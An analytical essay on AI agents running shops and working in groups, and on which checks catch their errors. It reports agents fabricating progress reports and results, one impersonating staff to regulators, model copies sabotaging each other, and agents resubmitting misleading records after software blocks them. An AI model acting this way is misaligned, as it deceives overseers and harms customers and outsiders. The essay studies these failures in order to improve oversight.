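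Andon Labs' questions also make it hard to judge Luna's final decision. Andon Labs told Luna to reread the attendance rules and then asked whether a frequently late employee was still a good fit, which more or less suggested the answer. A better test would give a fresh copy of the model the policy and the full staff record without singling out an employee. The record should include any other complaints, since SFGate reports that the worker also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its credit card.

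Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and rejected the idea that the case showed an AI being more ruthless. That is fair, but months of tolerance followed by dismissal under a rule the manager had forgotten wasn't especially kind either. The worker had some protection because Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay.

Andon Labs' profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". In this case, people noticed the problem, prompted the agent, checked its answer and spoke for the company when it ended the job.

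### Eggs without a stove

Mona's best-known mistake was to order 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

Fresh tomatoes were also spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest purchases to customers, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

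Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suggested that the odd orders came from Mona's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. This could explain the napkins and gloves if they arrived in several batches. It could also explain why Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

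It doesn't explain the tomatoes. Mona remembered that the fresh ones had spoiled and bought the cans as a solution, so its mistake was thinking that canned tomatoes belong in a fresh sandwich. The eggs are harder to classify. Mona ordered them in the first week of stocking the café, when it had less history to forget, and it may never have had a list of the kitchen's equipment. But Mona suggested the oven after the staff told it about the problem, so missing information was not the only trouble.

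Supervision failed in the same way for both orders. Either nobody with the power to stop them checked them first, or somebody did and let them through. If a procurement sub-agent placed the egg order, two agents could have asked which menu item needed eggs. The baristas noticed the mistakes, but they worked under Mona and saw the goods only after the café had bought them.

The simplest remedy would be to ask a barista to approve any product the café has never stocked. For repeat orders, software could compare the quantity with last month's use. A second copy of Gemini might also have caught the eggs if it had the menu and an equipment list, but it might have accepted the oven idea too. An owner could test this in an afternoon by showing the order to twenty fresh copies.

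### Who noticed

In the office shops, people outside the chain of command often caught what both agents had missed. The same happened in the larger businesses, where many of those people were the agents' employees.

| Error | Main cause | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Luna didn't apply its attendance policy | It lost track of a stored rule, and nobody checked | Andon Labs |
| Mona bought 120 eggs | It lacked or ignored a fact about the kitchen | Baristas |
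| Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes | Poor judgment about sandwiches | Baristas, after the purchase |
| Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen | It had no way to look at the street | The police |
| Luna took an electrical cover for a loose coaster | It misread photos of the shop floor | A shop clerk |

Luna has made the coaster mistake repeatedly, each time asking the clerk, Felix, to remove the cover. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility when people need time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* likewise describes a loss-making shop with contented staff.

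Felix's selective obedience is useful to the shop. If Luna mistakes an electrical cover for a coaster, a clerk who can see the mistake can ignore the instruction. An owner who replaced Felix with an agent as obedient as Andon Labs' AI workers of 2025 would lose this check. Selective obedience also makes Luna's record hard to judge, because nobody knows how many bad instructions the staff have quietly ignored.

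Some of the people who checked Mona's work had never agreed to do so. The police asked for revisions to Mona's sketch, which was part of an application for outdoor seating. When Mona makes a mistake with an order, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison argues that in an experiment like this, a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. He is right, and this would take little work at a café with ten customers a day. The reviewer could also have stopped the emails in the employees' names.

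### A claim about vending machines

In June 2026, Petersson doubted that humans could do much better than the AI at running the vending business in Anthropic's office. Three months later, SFGate described Andon Market as running through its money, but Andon Market is a shop that has to pay rent and employees and attract passers-by. Its losses don't refute his claim about the vending business, and success in the vending business wouldn't show that Luna can run a shop.

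Petersson makes the same distinction. He told Fortune that AI performs better in simpler operations, and joked that nobody has found a way to connect software to a coffee maker. He said AI could already run a vending company, and estimated that it would be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. The two-year forecast seems optimistic, given that his firm's agent was struggling to sell candles.

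Fortune gives no profit figures or human comparison to support his claim, even for vending. The founders think models still do worse than a decent human in the simulation. This doesn't contradict him, because the simulation has dishonest suppliers, while the office has friendly customers. But nobody has published a test in which a person and an AI take turns running the same fridge.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how people read these results. The firm has worked with AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Its founders told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they don't want to build a worldwide chain of AI-run shops. But in September the firm announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store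 Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing.

That goes too far, since Andon Labs itself published the story of the eggs and reported that Luna had forgotten its own policy. But Andon Labs sells both AI tests and agents, so it can gain publicity from funny failures as well as from claims of near-human performance. An owner thinking of using Pion should ask for the shop's full accounts, including rent, wages, token costs and the hours that Andon Labs' staff spend stepping in.

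## Agent villages and companies staffed by AI

AI agents have also worked together for months outside Andon Labs' shops. The non-profit Sage, through its AI Digest project, runs the AI Village, where a group of agents has worked on weekdays since April 2025. Some of their jobs have been commercial. Unlike Project Vend, the village has public logs, which show agents from several companies checking and accepting each other's claims, and sometimes overruling each other.

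Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer, an internet connection, an email account and a place in a shared group chat, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. After every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes. The organisers usually set a new goal each week and otherwise send only a few messages. Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours.

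The village almost always mixes models. In the first week of June 2026, seven of its 18 agents ran on different versions of Claude. Binksmith mentions one pair of agents that ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different scaffolding. They worked together in the village for four months. The organisers noticed no major difference in competence between them, and Binksmith doesn't describe either as managing the other.

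AI Digest uses Claude models to write most of its summaries of the logs, and warns that the summaries may contain mistakes. An early sales contest shows that the warning is needed.

### Four merchandise shops

In June 2025 the organisers told four agents to open a merchandise shop each and said that the most profitable shop would win. The agents designed T-shirts and stickers and sold them through Printful, which prints items to order. After about three weeks the organisers opened the agents' Printful accounts and announced the results, which AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces. The last column below comes from AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

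| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders in the Printful account | Orders in the AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenAI's o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | None, because it never listed a product |

The summary is wrong about three of the four shops, probably because it repeats what the agents believed. The organisers said that o3 thought it had no orders and that Opus seemed to have misread the Printful website. A manager judging these shops by their logs would have made the same mistakes, whatever model it ran on. The organisers got the right numbers from the sales records.

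The agents also made the same mistakes across companies. Most of the T-shirts were on sale in only one size because the agents hadn't realised they had to click on each size separately in Printful. Customers pointed this out after the contest, when one had already bought an extra-small shirt that didn't fit. Viewers, who could still write in the chat at the time, invented market news, including a 225% rise in squirrel merchandise. Gemini switched to squirrel designs and Sonnet made a squirrel shirt.

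The most effective check came from a rival, o3. Opus had been advertising a mysterious 38.5% discount in its shop, so o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. As a rival, o3 had a reason to look, and it tested the shop instead of asking Opus. But it had no power over Opus, which presented the article as part of the mystery.

Otherwise the agents were not very competitive. They kept helping each other with technical problems even after the organisers told them to compete, so the instruction to win changed their aims less than it changed those of the later models in Andon Labs' simulated markets.

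### A false target and a shop full of fables

The village has raised money for charity twice. In 2025 the agents collected $1,984. In spring 2026 a newer group, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, collected $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders.

For weeks the 2026 group thought it was beating the previous year's fundraising total. The agents had mistaken a figure of $232 on one old fundraising page for that total, and they celebrated when they passed it. AI Digest reports that a human organiser eventually gave them the real total. This kind of shared error is particularly hard to catch from inside the group, because an agent that compared progress with the target, without checking the target itself, would have found nothing wrong.

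Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the smaller total mainly to a loss of human interest, partly because viewers could no longer join the chat. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. The smaller total therefore doesn't mean that the newer models were worse fundraisers.

In July 2026 the organisers gave Claude Fable 5 its own shop and told it to maximise profit. By early November it had about 20 orders and $360 in profit, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*. That is about $18 in profit per order, compared with $5.25 for Opus 4 in the 2025 contest, but Opus took more orders in three weeks than Fable did in four months. Neither shop's profit would cover much of the village's running costs, which Binksmith put at around $10,000 a month in June 2026.

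Fable built the shop around a fox curled up in the shape of a comma and wrote a story for each design. It took readers' requests by email, usually answering within hours, and did a lot of unpaid work for other agents. In August an organiser asked every agent whether its work served its goal. Fable concluded that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion".

Claudius had a similar weakness, but its customers constantly asked for favours. Fable had far fewer customers and still drifted towards being pleasant, which fits Petersson's view that these models remain helpful assistants regardless of their prompt. But Fable couldn't contact strangers without the organisers' approval, so a more single-minded seller might not have sold much more.

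### Who believed whom

Kozobarich describes a group of agents building a game together, each of which secretly rolled a virtual die every day to find out whether it had to sabotage the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine update that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this at once but later backed down. Sonnet denied having said it, and when Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat.

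Several agents began to doubt the record. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Seymour gave way to Claudius in a similar way. The saboteur's job was to deceive the others, so Sonnet's denial may have been part of the game. Opus 4.5's apology is more worrying, because anyone could still read the evidence.

Another false belief spread between models from different companies. Around the end of May 2026, agents searching the village's history found nothing for two consecutive days. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been writing about a "temporal bleed" in the records, and Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took up the idea. Agents spent hours theorizing about the gap. AI Digest recounts that Opus 4.7, which had been told in its instructions that the village ran on weekdays, then pointed out that the missing days were a Saturday and a Sunday.

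So Opus 4.7 corrected an error that two other Claude models and models from Google and DeepSeek had accepted. Opus 4.7 is a different release from the other two Claude models, so this doesn't show what an exact copy would have done. But solving the mystery only took rereading the instructions, not new information or a rare skill.

DeepSeek-V3.2 often received such corrections. In September 2026 it reported that it had posted seven comments on other people's software projects and gave its own work a score of 98.2. Opus 4.8 looked where the comments should have been and found that none had ever appeared. A broken tool had been failing silently, and DeepSeek had filled in the missing results itself. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek then lowered its score to about 30.

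Repeating the original procedure is a weaker check than examining it. Claude Opus 5 spent months disproving mathematical conjectures and asked other agents to run its checking program. Four ran it on one result and found no fault. Two others, including GPT-6 Astra, read the code instead and found two defects.

In an anti-poverty project, no agent is reported to have stopped a false claim in time. The agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which sent a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the site to check more than 100 million people. Kozobarich explains that this can happen because an agent's summaries keep a conclusion but drop the doubts that went with it.

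Human corrections did not always work either. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own search as proof that there was something to find.

### Leaders the agents chose

In January 2026 the organisers asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the week's goal. Three candidates tied with nine votes each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the run-off by seven votes to one. Its project was a text game. The game needed four rounds of repairs, and several of them introduced new faults. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that agents repeatedly declared the game free of broken links, but the next agent then found serious problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much of the testing without being assigned to it.

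Another experiment that spring more closely resembled the pairing of Seymour and Claudius. The organisers asked five agents to train their own leader. After several failures with smaller models, the agents used Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the five was already an ordinary copy of Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted that copy to answer as an ideal leader would, then trained a second copy on 22 of its answers. Such light training changes a model's manner much more than its knowledge, so the leader was nearly a copy of one of its workers.

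The leader spent the first week of June directing Kimi, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as they built a dashboard of village statistics. It handed out tasks in rounds, often with the order "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." The agents could vote it out at any time but never did. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes them as completely uncritical of it to the end.

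The leader's title may have had little to do with this obedience. AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* reports that other agents agreed to all 111 of the leader's requests and carried out 99% of them. But Opus 4.8 had no authority over anyone during its time in the village, and others still agreed to 98% of its requests and carried out 96%. Because these agents agree to almost everybody's requests, the lack of rebellion among Andon Labs' agents in 2025 is even weaker evidence of what those agents wanted.

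The team was accidentally tested without its leader on the last day, when the leader ran out of credits for about an hour. According to the leader's own notes, the team merged eight pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) during that time. Overall, it merged 60 in about 20 working hours, or three an hour, so it was at least as busy without its leader. But the leader had already planned the project and handed out work that morning, and the late changes may have been small. An owner could learn more by repeating the interruption at random times.

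The near-copies did catch one error. Kimi, the worker, found a line of code that had been scrambling the order of the dashboard's reports, and the leader agreed and started fixing it. But all five agents missed a more obvious fault. They forgot to exclude people from the statistics, so even after the code had passed 392 tests, the dashboard presented a staff member named Adam as a highly competitive AI model.

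#### A helper for everyone

Opus 4.8 later received the broadest job in the village, helping all the other agents achieve their goals. It ran a shared website and checked other agents' work, but it spent more and more of its time publishing fiction and poetry by Gemini 2.5 Pro. By early November it had published 4,634 poems. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes its verdict when the period ended: "So my proxy (poems shipped, flawlessly) never drifted; the goal did."

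Opus served Gemini first without being told to, because Gemini produced the most work for it and Opus could count each poem as a small success. A shop manager could likewise come to favour whichever worker sends the most messages. Counting how much help each agent received would have revealed the imbalance within weeks.

### What a title does to copies

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents, all running on one model, had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some were given a list of teams to fill, and some had a designated CEO whose assignments the other agents had to take. How the groups were organized had little effect, and all the games were bad.

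Every group failed the test, so it gives little evidence about which was best organised, though the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a business by appointing a chief executive. Anthropic's published figures for teamwork also average the three arrangements together, but they do show large differences between models. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs.

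Copies given incompatible tasks behaved differently from Seymour and Claudius. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. The copies sabotaged one another for up to four hours, shutting down each other's processes, locking each other's accounts and disguising their own software as somebody else's.

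Different instructions can therefore give copies conflicting aims, at least briefly. But many copies called a truce once they understood that the others were following orders too. Claude Mythos 5 reached truces most often, in 98% of its 120 runs.

Another of Anthropic's tests concerns what a manager can learn by talking to its workers. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models were right 17–36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This adds to the case for letting a shop's manager read the records itself.

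### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff went further than Andon Labs and gave AI agents most of the jobs at HurumoAI, a start-up that set out to make an AI agent application. He was the only human there. In a Wired article excerpted in Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, he describes five AI employees, including Ash Roy, the chief technology and product officer. Kyle was the chief executive and Megan ran marketing, according to UX Magazine's *a job is not just a bundle of skills*. But Futurism reports that Ratliff made the decisions, so Kyle had less power than his title suggests.

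The press accounts don't identify the model behind these agents. StationLM, which summarises a podcast interview with Ratliff, says only that he created and managed them on Lindy, a platform for AI assistants. They may all have been copies of one model.

Ratliff said in Wired and on his podcast *Shell Game* that the agents gave him progress reports about work nobody had done. He could compare those reports with the product. Such agents keep a growing log as their memory, so they can later treat an invented result as fact. Kyle also made up a life story, claiming to have attended Stanford.

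The agents also kept talking to each other unchecked, much as Seymour and Claudius did on their nights of "eternal transcendence". Ratliff discussed the need for triggers and stop conditions in an interview with Clearer Thinking. A trigger is an event that wakes an agent, such as a new message. If each of five agents answers every message from a colleague, one message leads to four replies, and those to sixteen more.

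HurumoAI is weaker evidence than the village because Ratliff chose the episodes for a story, and agents making things up unchecked are more interesting to read about than agents doing routine work correctly.

### Comparing the groups

| Case | Models | Roles | Who caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two | Same | Assigned manager and worker | Mostly people; the manager refused some requests |
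| Merchandise contest, 2025 | Mixed, with two Claude versions | Assigned rivals | o3, customers and organisers |
| Text game, January 2026 | Mixed | Elected leader; testers emerged | The next agent to test it |
| Dashboard, June 2026 | Mixed, with a leader and worker that were nearly copies | Assigned leader, trained by its workers | The near-copy worker; staff noticed what all five missed |
| Individual goals, July–November 2026 | Mixed, with many Claude versions | Assigned goals; checkers emerged | Other agents, often from another company |
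| HurumoAI | Not stated | Assigned executives and staff | Ratliff |

Emergent checkers have the better record in this table because they usually checked the work directly, whether it was a checkout page, a missing comment or a line of code. Seymour mostly relied on what Claudius told it about the shop. An appointed manager could also check directly if it had the access and the instructions.

None of these cases is directly comparable to Project Vend. The village mixes models, its agents do different work, and most of them have no money to give away and no customers pleading for it. If its agents catch more of each other's errors than Seymour did, the reason could be the variety of models, the easier tasks or the larger number of readers.

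The village's logs could still help answer part of the question. They cover four months in which two copies of Opus 4.5 worked beside models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Researchers could request the data, collect the false claims that either copy made in the chat, and compare how often the other copy corrected them with how often agents running on other models did after reading the same messages.

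## Choosing checks other than a same-model manager

In the AI Village, the agents that found mistakes had usually looked at the work itself. A shop can get much the same effect from its software, its division of labour or a person who approves the final step, each of which suits different kinds of mistakes. Some of these cost far less than a second agent that can exchange messages all night.

| Check | What it is good for | Main cost | How it fails |
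|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory procedure | Prices and delivery dates based on guesses | Slower, dearer quotes | The worker forgets the step or invents the result |
| Fixed rule in software | Anything with a number and a limit, such as a sale below cost | Sound requests that the rule blocks | A bad deal complies with the rule |
| Better information | Mistakes caused by a missing fact | Keeping the records accurate | The worker reads the fact and misjudges it |
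| Specialist worker | Muddle from doing too many jobs at once | Another agent's tokens | Nobody checks the specialist |
| Reviewer on another model | Some mistakes peculiar to the worker's model | Tokens, and sound work that it rejects | It misses what all models miss |
| Human approval | Requests that look absurd to a person | Time and delay | The mistake never reaches the person, or the person stops reading closely |

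### Procedures and fixed rules

Anthropic concludes from the success of its compulsory price and delivery check that bureaucracy matters, because a checklist preserves what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. Anthropic gives no figures for the check's effect, and some of the improvement came from the better research tools that Claudius received.

The procedure was only an instruction in a prompt. Such instructions work up to a point, and firmer ones later curbed Seymour's rambling, but an agent can lose track of them, as Luna did with its attendance policy. An agent can also appear to follow an instruction without doing the work. In an example from Andon Labs, Petersson asked an agent running on a small OpenAI model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent sent him a link to an invented file and a summary of its findings, including wear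 on the cabinet hinges that had supposedly been repaired. This response would have satisfied any procedure that only required a report.

Software is harder to satisfy. A quoting tool could fetch the supplier's price itself and refuse to send a quote without one.

Ordinary code can also do more of the shop's work than its owner might expect. In *AutoVend*, one agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The test compared five models with a fixed program that estimated demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocked each site weekly and tried small price changes. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with 309,000, but the other four models ended between 92,000 and 148,000, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 103,000. This suggests that an owner should let code handle the restocking before adding an AI manager to supervise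 it. It doesn't show that code could replace Claudius, because the program didn't have to deal with customers pleading in a chat.

One *AutoVend* run also shows why a rule should stay in place after an agent seems to have learned it. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests, each for four units of a product when the warehouse held only three. The software rejected them, and the agent corrected itself. Five days later it made the same four requests.

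*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fixed rules help. Six agents, each on a different model, did radiology paperwork for invented patients, such as recording whether anyone had told the ward about a finding. Each agent worked through 91 cases under each of three arrangements. The software applied its checks just before an entry went into the record, and an agent could revise a blocked entry twice.

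| Safeguard | Cases with a serious error | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permissions only | 19.4% | No blocks |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and a second model as checker | 13.2% | 68% |

The rules and the checker together cut serious errors by about a third. The drop from the rules alone was small enough to be chance. One rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status that had no defined test, caused half of the rules' unnecessary blocks. An owner can probably find and fix a rule like that by reading the list of blocked requests after the first week.

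Of the 170 cases with at least one correct block, 41 still had a serious error at the end. Some agents deleted the claim the software had flagged and resubmitted the rest, which was still misleading. Anthropic's shop had a similar problem when refunds replaced discounts.

### Information that the worker can use

Anthropic's stock list with purchase costs and its payment links can help with any sale, whether or not the worker thinks of asking anyone.

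The information has to be detailed enough for the decision. In one *AutoVend* run, Kimi K3 saw the correct total of 4,701 units in the warehouse and planned deliveries to seven sites. The software rejected all 49 items on the list because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products.

An agent can also misjudge what it has read. Eminovic and colleagues put a misleading document into 43 of their cases, such as a letter from another hospital that named the wrong side of the body. Agents opened it 83% of the time, and equally often in the cases they got right and the cases they got wrong. They had correct information too, but they cited the misleading document as the source for more than half of their serious false statements in these cases.

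Seymour was in the same position when it read the forged board minutes. More documents would not have helped without a way to tell which ones to trust. The shop's software could label every record with its origin and flag any customer document that contradicts the owner's instructions. Eminovic and colleagues similarly suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source.

### A specialist instead of a boss

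Clothius, the merchandise agent, did better than Seymour, which Anthropic attributes partly to Clothius and Claudius having separate duties. Clothius had its own tools for putting an image on a T-shirt or hat and ordering the result, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

The comparison is a little unfair to Seymour. Clothius made products people wanted, so its contribution appeared in the accounts, but a good manager mostly prevents losses, which the accounts don't show. Clothius also wasn't checking anybody's work. The branded hats that sold so cheaply were among its own products, and evidently nobody corrected the price in time. A specialist may make fewer mistakes because it has less to keep track of, but the owner still needs a way to catch the ones it makes.

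Anthropic's game-building study offers some support for separate duties. As its groups of copies grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the shared program. The drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of these conflicts because each agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents worked on the same files.

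The usual solution was therefore to avoid interfering with each other, at least until the newest model in the study. However, an accepted change was not necessarily a good one.

Specialisation also appeared in another of Anthropic's tests, in which 45 agents running on Mythos Preview looked for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the areas that the separate agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw, so part of the group's advantage came from being free to search elsewhere.

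### What hierarchies did in controlled trials

In Anthropic's game-building study, groups with an appointed chief executive did about as badly as the others. This is weak evidence about shops, because the chief executive assigned work but had no spending to approve.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison across nine models and six kinds of task, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. In the hierarchical teams, an orchestrator agent handed out parts of the task and combined the results.

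| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the business's operations. The crafting game doesn't divide this way: a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The hierarchical teams split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting took effort.

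Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks alone. An experienced Claudius is well above that level at selling snacks. On the workplace tasks, which most resemble a shop's administration, using a team made almost no difference. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so teams would presumably improve even less on today's single agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator, which could catch some errors before combining the results. This is a good reason to put an orchestrator over a team that a business already needs, but a poor reason to create a team.

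*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that required linking several facts. It explains the result with a theorem about information. Suppose the facts X reach the manager only through the worker's message Y, and the manager bases its decision Z on that message alone. Then

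I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The decision can't reflect more of the facts than the message contained. If Claudius leaves out that a customer has already had a refund, Seymour can't recover the omission by thinking harder, only by reading the sales record.

A hierarchy can also lead a business to act less ethically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks that set profit against ethics, such as raising a bank's profits without discriminatory lending. The organisations did better on the business goals but worse on the model developer's published principles. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap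 was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the cases in which an agent had refused the job.

Part of the gap arose because, when one agent refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple review steps did not close the gap. The test graded Claude models for ethics in an artificial conflict, which is quite different from running a snack shop, where Seymour's fault was that it gave in too easily. But an owner who builds a larger, more profit-minded hierarchy should check how it treats customers as well as what it earns.

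None of these trials tested a manager that can veto a worker's favours to persistent customers.

### A reviewer built on another model

The case for a different model is that its errors overlap less with the worker's. How much this helps depends on the model, and choosing a cheap one to save money can cancel the benefit. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, found 20% of the errors on average, while a fresh session of Claude found 27% in Claude's own work.

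The results also varied with the kind of work. The fresh Claude session scored higher than every outside reviewer on code but lower than all of them on written tutorials. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. A shop's work includes both written promises and arithmetic, so neither result applies to it directly.

A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false complaints appeared to come from such gaps, and in most of those the reviewer reported that a real tool or feature did not exist. In a shop, a reviewer like that might block an order for a new drink because it did not recognize the brand.

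Eminovic and colleagues nearly tested what happens when an owner replaces a same-model checker. Their checker ran on Google's Gemma-4-31B, as did one of the six agents. For that agent and one other, they repeated the trial with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. Serious errors did not fall. The new checker blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for the original, and a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary. The trial was too small to rule out a drop of about four percentage points in the serious error rate, but it does not support the idea that a larger model from another company solves the problem.

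Wrongly rejecting a worker's request does little harm when the worker can respond. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's tests, software rejected correct pieces of code at random. Rejecting one in ten reduced the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, because the agents nearly always left the code working when they tried to repair it. Rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of checking. A shop can similarly reduce the harm from its reviewer's mistakes by having the reviewer return doubtful requests with a reason. The worker can then, for example, attach a missing receipt before the customer hears a refusal.

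### A person at the last step

An owner could extend the purchase step that stopped the $5 MacBooks to prices, refunds and credit. Seymour handled roughly 900 requests for leniency. At two minutes each, a person would have needed about 30 hours, spread over months, to decide them. For a business of this size, that may well cost less than building, prompting and monitoring an AI manager, but customers would have to wait for a decision while the person was asleep.

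A person's attention is the weaker point. Cuadron and Gupta cite several studies from 2026 in which people were reviewing agents' code less thoroughly over time. Somebody who sees a long series of reasonable refunds will start approving them without looking. The shop can protect that attention by using fixed rules for the obvious cases. Software could approve any ordinary sale above the price floor, refuse any sale below cost and send only the rest to a person. If the rest came to a tenth of 900 requests, reviewing them would take the person three hours, instead of 30 hours for all 900.

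### The experiment nobody has run

An owner choosing between these checks would want to see them tried on the same shop and customers. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published such a test. It would need four versions of the shop, identical except for the check:

- no manager
- a manager on the worker's own model
- a manager on a different model
- a fixed rule in software

The first stage could run on old requests, without involving customers. Two people would take several hundred requests from the shop's log and decide which ones the shop should have approved, using the records as they stood at the time. They would then plant errors among the requests. Some should be mistakes the worker really made, with names and amounts changed, and others should be mistakes people invented, to reveal any blind spot the manager and worker share.

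The set also needs sound requests that look suspicious, such as a second refund for a customer whose parcels really did go missing twice. Otherwise a manager could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Both managers should see the same records and be about equally strict on a practice set, and nobody should change the prompts or the rule once the test begins. It is also worth copying Eminovic and colleagues, who ran one correct answer and one typical error for every case through their scoring software to make sure it could tell them apart.

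Old requests can't show whether a worker stops asking for favours, or whether customers find ways to get around a new manager. A second stage would run in the live shop, which would switch between the four versions in random order. Each version should run for several weeks, since Claudius seems to have needed time to wear Seymour down. Staff posing as customers would introduce the planted errors, and a person would still approve the final step in all four versions. The software would record what the shop would have lost without that person.

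Three measures would decide the result:

- catch rate = harmful requests stopped ÷ all harmful requests
- false refusal rate = sound requests refused ÷ all sound requests
- net profit = sales − cost of goods − refunds and credits − running costs, including the check

The count of harmful requests has to include any that the worker never sent to its manager. The rates for harmful and sound requests should also be read together, since a strict manager may refuse sound requests almost as often as harmful ones, as the GPT reviewers did with code.

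The numbers in this example are invented. The shop gets 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 sound. Each harmful request that goes through costs $20, and each sound one that goes through earns $5. The example leaves out costs that are the same in all four versions.

| Invented example | No manager | Same-model manager | Different-model manager | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
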